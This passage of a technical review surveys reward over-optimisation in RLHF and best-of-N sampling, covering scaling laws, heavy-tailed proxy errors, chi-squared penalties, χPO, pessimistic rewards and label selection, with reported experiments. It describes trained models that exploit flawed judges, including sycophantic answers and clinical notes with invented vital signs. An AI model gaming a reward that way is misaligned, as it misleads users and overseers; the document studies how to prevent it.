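Direct preference methods also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with seven values of β each. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, the best policy often appeared after training on only a quarter of the data. IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, was less prone to over-optimisation, as were the larger models. These curves can't separate the two kinds of error, because DPO's minimiser on a limited dataset may be far from π*. A late decline could therefore come from noisy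 preferences, poor coverage or both.

More recent work measures how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider responses with independent, normally distributed true rewards. They prove that M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats can raise the true reward by at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

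where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the data can do no better than identify the best relevant one among them. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by only 38 per cent if p = 1. The useful KL budget grows in proportion to log M.

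Their experiments treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. They tested best-of-N and a close approximation of the exact solution, which reweighted 8,192 responses per prompt by exp(r/β). For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a constant plus a multiple of √log M explained 99 per cent of the variation in peak true reward with either method, though a curve in log M fitted almost as well. So peak true reward depended on the amount of data in the same way for the nearly exact optimiser as for best-of-N.

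Their theorem doesn't predict a decline after the peak. The proxy in their proof is the average true reward given the comparisons, so the proxy and true reward agree on average for any policy chosen using that data. Excess KL budget therefore brings no benefit but does no harm. Over-optimisation occurs only when the proxy is miscalibrated on the responses it scores highly, as real reward models often are.

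### Unlimited proxy reward on a small budget

The overrated responses in the example had a proxy reward of only 2. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors that can be arbitrarily large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any reward level and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average proxy reward above that level and a KL divergence below that limit.

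One way to build such a policy is to choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses that score above it to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average proxy reward, and the KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rises. Suppose the reference model exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and c = 10. For t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to 1 per cent, which adds 0.15 nats of KL divergence. For t = 1,000,000, at least the same gain in reward adds only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−t), raising the probability to 1 per cent at t = 1,000 would add about 9.9 nats.

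If the true reward has a light tail, its average returns to the reference model's level as the KL divergence vanishes. The policy then earns an enormous proxy reward with no improvement in true reward. In this case there is no exact solution, because Z is infinite for every β and the objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the dynamics of training. A real model has a maximum response length, so it has finitely many possible responses and Z is finite, but a few extreme scores could still dominate Z.

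Light-tailed errors in the proxy reward are harmless if they are independent of the true reward. Multiplying by exp(r/β) then reweights the true reward and the error separately, and the covariance between the true and proxy rewards equals the variance of the true reward. If the true reward and the error are normal with equal variances, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward, at any β for which the solution exists.

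Measured reward models look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues used the open reward model Starling 7B to score 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

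Since Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall anyway, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality. Their counterexample has a standard normal true reward. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, yet nearly all of the highest scores go to mediocre responses. The average true reward levels off at 1 under extreme optimisation instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but high scores favour the upper end of the mediocre range.)

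### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

If the true reward has a peak, a developer would want to stop there. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study this in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* for methods that choose among sampled responses. They replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the reference model's responses, so u is uniform between 0 and 1.

Best-of-N can only move along the path in whole steps. Their alternative, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates n′ + 1 responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The extra response guarantees at least one candidate. The result has the density

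(1 + μu) exp(μ(u − 1)).

A single continuous setting, μ, controls Best-of-Poisson. Its density is similar in shape to that of the exact solution for percentile rewards, which is proportional to exp(u/β). Khalaf and colleagues find numerically that its KL divergence exceeds that of the exact solution with the same average percentile by at most 0.007 nats. At μ = 3, for example, the average percentile is 0.77, and the divergence is 0.495 nats for Best-of-Poisson and 0.494 for the exact solution. Best-of-N would have a divergence of 0.516 nats at that percentile if we allow fractional N, so the improvement over it is small.

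Best-of-Poisson needs few draws to come close to the exact solution because the objective here uses reward percentiles instead of raw rewards. With percentiles, the exact solution's coverage coefficient is about 1/β for small β, so β = 0.1 needs around ten draws. With raw rewards, the coefficient can grow exponentially in 1/β. Best-of-Poisson therefore doesn't avoid the large number of draws that matching π* for the original reward can require.

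Their algorithm for choosing when to stop is called HedgeTune:

1. Collect responses from the reference model and score them with both the proxy and the true reward.
2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
3. For a given setting of the sampler, estimate the slope of the average true reward. Each response contributes its true reward times the rate at which the setting changes the log probability of its percentile.
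4. Search for the setting at which the slope is zero.

The rate in step 3 is 1/N + log u for best-of-N and u − 1 + u/(μu + 1) for Best-of-Poisson. For the exact solution, it is u minus its average, which gives the covariance condition again. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1, so it peaks at the 92nd percentile and then drops. The average true reward under best-of-N rises from 0.19 with one draft to 0.68 with 12 or 13, then falls to 0.27 with 100.

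Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that the average true reward either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point as the setting changes. They state it for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 50th and 99th proxy percentiles and again above the 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-N then rises to 0.93 at N = 6, falls to about 0.05 at N = 450 and climbs to nearly 1 at N = 100,000. Their proof applies a rule about sign changes to a function that itself varies with the setting. The conclusion still holds when the true reward rises to a single peak and then falls as the proxy percentile increases, which may be a common case. Otherwise HedgeTune could stop at a dip, so plotting the whole curve would be wise.

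In the more realistic test, proxy reward models with 44 million parameters scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true reward. Over-optimisation was worse with noisy labels and with fewer comparisons. With a well-chosen β, soft best-of-N reached the peak true reward and stayed near it as the number of responses, N, grew. In some runs the true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was to leave the model unchanged. In others it fell and then recovered at large N.

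HedgeTune's main drawback is that step 1 needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once, with a stronger model as the judge, but the judge is then a proxy too, with errors of its own.

### Whether the route matters

Training doesn't follow the path of exact solutions, because its gradient gives more weight to responses that are already common. We can see this in the overrated-response example at β = 1/3 by treating each type as a single response with its own adjustable score and following the exact gradient in small steps. The first full step raises the score of good responses by 0.088 and that of overrated ones by 0.019, although the proxy gives the overrated ones a higher reward. The true reward climbs to about 0.57 before falling towards −0.29, whereas no exact solution exceeds 0.167 at any β.

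The apparently strong case for stopping early depends on good responses being more common than overrated ones. If the sign of every true reward is reversed, the common favourites are bad and the rare top scorers are excellent. The exact solution at β = 1/3 then has a true reward of 0.29, while the same training path first falls to −0.57.

An approximate method can also optimise a worse objective. GRPO's usual k3 penalty, placed in the loss, penalises KL(π_ref ‖ π), which increases only slightly when a rare response becomes common. At β = 1, without reward normalisation, the solution under this penalty gives overrated responses a probability of 0.46, compared with 0.06 under π*. Its true reward is −0.36, compared with 0.16 for π*.

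With pass/fail rewards, solving the objective exactly can be safer. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The exact solution multiplies the probabilities of all accepted answers by the same factor, so the share of them that are wrong is the same as under the reference model. The probability of a correct answer therefore never falls as β shrinks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that moving probability between correct and wrongly accepted answers leaves the reward unchanged if the acceptance rate stays fixed, and that shared parameters can link the probabilities of the two kinds of answer. A real network can therefore increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong, even though the exact solution for that prompt would keep it fixed.

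The clearest experimental evidence that the route to the target policy matters comes from resetting the reference model during training. In theory, k rounds at β, with a reset between rounds, are equivalent to a single round at β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) tested this on Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. It compared a run at β = 0.3 that reset the reference every 200 steps against a run at β = 0.06 without resets. At the point where the two targets should coincide, the proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets.

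The table shows how often the true reward model preferred each policy's summaries to the reference summaries, in per cent:

| Model | GRPO with fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Lowering β on the same schedule while keeping the original reference improved on a constant β but didn't match the resets.

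Ackermann and colleagues explain this by the shape of the reward around the policy. On a sharp peak, a slight change in the response causes a large change in proxy reward. If true quality varies smoothly, some of that change must be error. Long training between resets lets the policy settle in flatter regions, and they found the reward model's accuracy improved as the gradient shrank.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the route. Even if both runs had the same target, they may not have reached it. The runs also used their training library's standard KL estimate in the loss, which for GRPO is usually k3, and the equivalence fails for that penalty. With k3 in the overrated-response example, two rounds at β = 1 give the overrated responses a probability of 0.77, while one round at β = 0.5 gives 0.73. The resets may therefore have changed the target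 as well as the route.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried to reach flat regions directly, by replacing the KL penalty with a gradient penalty. They subtracted γ‖∇J‖² from the objective, where J is the average proxy reward and γ sets the penalty's strength. To estimate how the penalty changes with the weights, they computed the gradient, shifted the weights slightly along it, computed the gradient again on the same responses and used the difference. The table below gives percentages. GPT-4.1 Nano was the judge for AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. On the GSM8K maths problems, a small language model graded the answers during training, but the table gives the share that were actually correct.

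| Test and Qwen 2.5 size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Resets were less impressive on AlpacaFarm, where they beat the ordinary KL penalty only for the smallest of the three models.

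The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes continuous actions with normal noise, and text generation has neither. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a flat region where the proxy is wrong. A policy that always gives the overrated response has a gradient of exactly zero, so the penalty can't move it away and can help only by steering training elsewhere before that point.

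### Weak optimisation or a fixed target

The strongest reason for using a weak optimiser is that it doesn't find rare errors. Suppose one response in a million has a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 10, while a tenth of the rest are good and the others ordinary, with the same rewards as before. At β = 0.5, the exact solution gives the bad response a probability of 99.7 per cent. Best-of-1,000 returns it about once in a thousand tries and otherwise almost always returns a good response. PPO would probably never sample it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also notes that the behaviour an algorithm discovers depends on its search procedure and budget.

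That protection lasts only while the optimiser is weak. In the three-type example, best-of-N with N = 16 achieves a true reward of 0.55, higher than any exact solution, because its choice does not depend on how far the proxy overrates the worst responses. By N = 100 its true reward has fallen to −0.27. Soft best-of-N with β = 0.8 levels off at 0.167 as the number of drafts grows. QAlign's results fit this pattern, since its error rate on GSM8K kept falling with more samples after best-of-N's had begun to rise.

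A fixed exact target also makes the outcome predictable. Given a sample of reference responses with both scores, a developer can weight them by exp(r/β) and estimate the true reward of π* for every β before any training. There is no comparable calculation for a PPO run, because its result can depend on the random seed, the batch size and the stopping time. However, the estimate can't account for errors that don't appear in the sample. With 100 scored responses in the three-type example, there is a 37 per cent chance that none is overrated, in which case the estimated true reward would keep rising as β falls to 0.

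A fixed target with a measured β seems safer when the reward is bounded and its errors are common enough to show up in testing. When the reward is learned and has rare, large errors, exact optimisation at a small β is probably worse than the imperfect training it would replace, and a developer who upgrades the optimiser should measure the best β again.

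## Which changes to the objective protect better than the KL penalty?

The KL penalty fails to stop a policy from exploiting rare, large reward errors because it rises only with the logarithm of the factor by which a response's probability changes. Suppose a policy raises one response's probability from 0.0001 to 0.1 and shrinks all the others in proportion. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.60 nats. If the response had started at 0.000001, the divergence would be 1.06 nats. The reward model's training data probably contain a hundred times fewer examples like the rarer response, but the penalty for moving to it is less than twice as large.

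The χ² (chi-squared) divergence charges for the ratio of the probabilities instead:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ (C_avg − 1),

where C_avg is the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over responses drawn from π. It is a milder relative of the coverage coefficient, which takes the largest ratio. The first move now costs 49.9 and the second about 5,000.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this is the right scale for reward errors. If a reward model's root-mean-square error is ε on the reference model's responses, its average error on the policy's responses is at most ε√C_avg. With ε = 0.1, all of the error could be on the response with probability 0.0001, whose reward would then be wrong by 10. A policy that gives this response a tenth of the time has an average error of 1, which is close to the bound. If the error were on the one-in-a-million response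 instead, and the policy gave that response a tenth of the time, the average error could reach 10.

### An exact solution that grows linearly

Replacing KL(π ‖ π_ref) in the objective with χ²(π ‖ π_ref) gives a different exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × max{(r(x, y) − λ)/β, 0},

where the number λ makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to one. A response's probability now grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially, and responses with rewards below λ disappear.

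In the earlier example with overrated responses, no exact solution under the KL penalty had a true reward above 0.167. Under the χ² penalty, the true reward reaches 0.67 at β = 0.12, where 83 per cent of responses are good and 17 per cent are overrated. As β falls to 0.12, the odds of an overrated response against a good one at most double. Below 0.12 these odds grow quickly, and by β = 0.01 every response is overrated, so the χ² penalty still needs a well-chosen β. Like stopping training early, it also assumes that common high-scoring responses are more trustworthy than rare ones.

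This solution is much easier to sample than π*. If rewards range from 0 to R, no response's probability rises by a factor of more than 1 + R/β, so rejection sampling takes at most that many draws on average. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is 21 draws, compared with 485 million under the KL penalty. It takes fewer draws because it raises the probability of high-reward responses by less. For the logic formula with 100 variables and one satisfying assignment, π* at β = 1/75 almost always gives that assignment, while the χ² version makes it only 76 times as likely as before, which is still too rare to find by sampling in practice.

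The odds between two given responses are now harder to calculate because they depend on λ, which a method like QAlign would have to estimate first.

### A one-line change to DPO

DPO requires a formula that gives the reward in terms of the policy. The χ² penalty alone doesn't provide one, because responses with different low rewards can all end up with probability zero. Huang and colleagues therefore charge for both divergences, β KL plus β χ². With z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), the exact solution then satisfies

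r(x, y) = β(z + log z) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels when we compare two responses, as in DPO. χPO is DPO with log z replaced by z + log z, plus a limit on the size of the implied reward gap. Suppose β = 0.05 and a policy makes one response 1,000 times as likely as before while leaving another unchanged. The implied reward gap is 0.35 under DPO but about 50 under χPO, which ordinary preference data would never support. In the overrated-response example, the combined penalty allows a true reward of about 0.57, slightly less than the χ² penalty alone.

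Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy that the data cover well. Ignoring constants, coming within ε of a comparison policy's expected true reward takes

C_avg × log(number of policies in the class)/ε²

preference pairs, where C_avg belongs to the comparison policy. DPO's guarantees instead require the data to cover every policy in the class. In an example they construct, DPO's shortfall shrinks only as 1/log n with n pairs, whatever the β, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. Halving the shortfall takes four times as much data with χPO, while with DPO the number of pairs has to be squared.

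However, the number of pairs the guarantee requires includes a large constant factor, exp(4R), which also appears in XPO's guarantee for comparisons. The best β depends on C_avg, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data. The guarantee assumes that the network can represent the new exact solution and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences don't fit any single reward, no algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee.

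They tested χPO on Reddit summaries. The table gives win rates in per cent:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the smaller β, DPO collapses but χPO doesn't. However, the same β gives χPO a stronger penalty, because χPO adds a second term to DPO's. At each method's best setting the difference is 0.7 points, well within the noise. The experiment shows that χPO is much less sensitive to a badly chosen β or to training for too long, but not that it produces a better policy than well-tuned DPO.

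### Pessimism without training

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the χ² penalty when choosing among sampled responses. They first work out why best-of-N gets worse when N is large. Best-of-N makes any response at most N times as likely as it was, so the average reward error on its output is at most ε√N. Its shortfall in true reward from a comparison policy is therefore at most about

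R × C_avg/N + ε√N,

ignoring logarithmic factors. More drafts shrink the first term but increase the second, and even the best choice of N can leave a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). The lowest shortfall that any method could guarantee is proportional to ε√C_avg. Making the reward model a thousand times more accurate would then improve the guarantee for best-of-N by a factor of only a hundred.

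Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the χ² solution:

1. Draw N responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which max{(r − λ)/β, 0} averages 1 over these responses. This takes one pass through the sorted scores.
3. Go through a second set of N responses, accepting each with probability max{(r − λ)/β, 0} × β/(R − λ), and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one more draw.

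Here β controls how cautious the method is, while the number of draws, N, affects only the computation. When β is proportional to ε/√C_avg, the method's guarantee is the best possible up to a constant factor, and the number of draws needed is proportional to R/β, up to a logarithmic factor. Extra draws can't push the true reward below the guaranteed level. However, the right β depends on the reward model's error and the coverage of a good policy, which a developer usually doesn't know.

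Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, and four reward models. The table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over the reference model, with InferenceTimePessimism first and best-of-N second in each pair:

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (maths and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
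| Gemma, 2 billion | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo, 7 billion | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic method helps most when the reward model is poor. With the smallest reward model, best-of-N gave clearly worse GSM8K answers than the untouched model. Most of the other differences are within the margins of error, which are 4 to 6 points on MMLU and MATH. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues picked its best β but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

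They expected small differences on these tasks. When every answer is either right or wrong, the best policy spreads its probability over the correct answers in proportion to their probability under the reference model. Its average and largest ratios are then equal. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal in that case.

### When winning is what counts

Sriraman and Block (2026) object to how the earlier analysis measures success in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Developers rarely observe a numerical true reward. They usually ask which of two responses a judge prefers, so Sriraman and Block study the win rate against a random response from the reference model, counting a tie as half a win. They measure the reward model's error by how often it orders two responses from the reference model differently from the true reward.

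This limits the effect of rare responses. A response with probability 0.0001 appears in only about 0.02 per cent of pairs, so even an enormous error in its reward has little effect on the pairwise error. Finding a response with an enormous true reward also adds less to the objective, because it counts as one win, just as a slightly better response does. The lower bound against best-of-N relied on rare responses with very high true rewards, which now count no more than any other win. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is then optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

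Best-of-N still causes reward hacking when N is too large. In the overrated-response example, best-of-16 wins 73 per cent of comparisons with the reference model, but best-of-100 wins only 35 per cent. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and returning a random one from the top N/M by proxy reward. With M fixed, this approaches the reference model restricted to its top-scoring 1/M of responses as N grows, and a finite N lowers the win rate by at most about 1/N. With M = 10 in the example, 90 per cent of the returned responses are good and the win rate is 86 per cent. With M = 100, every returned response is overrated, so M must be chosen as carefully as N.

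That limiting policy is also an exact solution, for a penalty on any probability the policy gives a response beyond M times its reference probability. It is easier to compute than either π* or the χ² solution. A sampler needs only the score that marks the top 1/M of responses, not exponentials of rewards, and it finds a response above that score after M draws on average.

Sriraman and Block also construct cases where the χ² method's shortfall in win rate exceeds their own method's by any chosen factor. They also show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small shortfall in expected reward. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, and a developer has to decide which measure fits the task. Win rate seems reasonable for everyday writing or chat, but it is a poor measure where a few responses could do great harm, because a dangerous answer and a slightly dull one each count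 as a single loss.

### Lowering uncertain rewards

We can also keep the KL penalty and change the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score for each response with a probability distribution over scores, which could come from several separately trained reward models. An imaginary adversary then makes the distribution worse, but pays β times the KL divergence for changing it. The resulting reward is

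r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average runs over the possible scores. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The average is 1.4, and the adjusted reward is 1.24 at β = 5, −0.20 at β = 0.5 and −0.84 at β = 0.1. The adjusted reward approaches the average when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small. Some existing methods use the average and others use the lowest score. A third method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, which matches the formula for normally distributed scores. In this example, that formula gives −5.8 at β = 0.1, far below the lowest score of −1.

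The exact solution is still the reference model reweighted by exp(r̃/β), so it is generally as hard to sample from as π*. The extra computation comes from scoring each response several times.

Pessimism is a choice about safety and doesn't follow from the mathematics alone. If we follow the Bayesian reading of π* and average exp(r/β) over the possible scores, the adjusted reward becomes μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty makes a response more attractive. Adding an adversary reverses the sign of the uncertainty term.

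The protection also works only if σ is large where the reward model is wrong. At β = 0.5, lowering an overrated response's proxy reward from 2 to its true value of −1 requires a standard deviation of 1.7 across the reward models. If they all make the same mistake, σ is near zero and the proxy reward barely changes. With only five models, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of 71 per cent. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, so the case for tying the size of the correction to β is theoretical for now.

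### Guarding against the wrong choice

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* drops the KL penalty. It assumes that the rewards of all responses to a prompt could be wrong by a total of δ, and chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall relative to the best policy for the same corrected rewards. This makes the method less cautious than one that maximises the worst possible reward.

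The exact solution gives every response except the top-scoring one a probability of max{(r − t)/δ, 0} for some threshold t, and gives the top-scoring one the remaining probability. In the four-response example with δ = 2, t is 1.5, so C gets 0.25 and D gets 0.75. The solution doesn't use the reference probabilities. As δ grows, the policy approaches a uniform choice among all possible responses, nearly all of which are gibberish in the case of text.

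With a short list of responses, computing this solution takes little more than sorting. For a language model it is harder to compute than π*, because the threshold gives every possible text equal weight, and samples from the reference model provide little information about most of them. The practical version estimates a bonus from each group of sampled responses and adds it to the reward in GRPO. It also rescales the tiny probabilities of whole responses within each group, so it is only loosely connected to the exact solution. When another reward model stood in for the true reward, this version peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. The more cautious method, which maximises the worst possible reward, reached only 0.79. These results are encouraging for the bonus, but the exact solution seems a poor target for text.

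### Labelling the responses that optimisation would reach

A developer with a small budget for expert labels could correct the reward before optimising it. The usual practice is to label ordinary responses from the current model, which rarely include the ones that the reward overrates. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which responses to label instead. They prove that the regret from optimising a corrected reward is at most

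(1/(2β)) × coverage × variance of the remaining reward error,

with the variance measured over the distribution that supplies the labelled responses. The coverage factor is large if optimisation could make a response common that this distribution rarely contains.

Envelope sampling assumes that the true reward is reasonably close to the current one. For each response, it takes the highest probability that the exact solution could give under any reward that close, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one. The resulting distribution, called the envelope, has the smallest worst-case coverage factor. To sample from it, a developer trains a model against the uncorrected reward, draws responses from that model, and keeps the less likely ones more often.

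The first experiment restricted a question-answering model to two answers, the correct one and a wrong one that the user had said they believed. This let Dandapanthula and colleagues compute π* exactly, so optimiser error could not affect the result. The reward came from an automated judge that preferred answers agreeing with the user. The untrained model was wrong on 3.1 per cent of questions, while π* for the judge's reward at β = 0.25 was wrong on 37.7 per cent. The error was still above 33 per cent after 256 labels on ordinary responses, but was 2.1 per cent after the same number on envelope samples. Collecting a label for every answer took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the untrained model. The ratio, about 31, is close to one over the untrained model's error rate, as their theory predicts.

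The second experiment was closer to real use. Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a larger model scored the notes for completeness. That judge rewarded invented measurements. In one conversation the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note gave a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other readings, and the judge awarded full marks. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and DPO then trained the note-writer for 128 updates:

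| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The labels prevented harm but improved the notes only slightly, raising quality by less than 0.01 over the untrained model. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for physicians, so the quality scores reflect its errors. With three training runs per method, the 19-point gap in fabrication has a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 41 points.

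The final step still optimises a reward with a KL penalty, so its exact solution is as hard to compute as π* for any other reward. The envelope can be even harder to compute. In one simulation at β = 0.5, rejection sampling would need about 240,000 proposals for each accepted response. The clinical experiment avoided this by adjusting the assumed size of the reward error until the sampler accepted 80 per cent of proposals.

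Developers may not always need the envelope, since labelling ordinary samples from the model trained against the flawed judge also worked in both experiments. The envelope did better in simulations where the judge overrated several rare responses by different amounts, because the trained model mostly produced the most overrated one and seldom the others.
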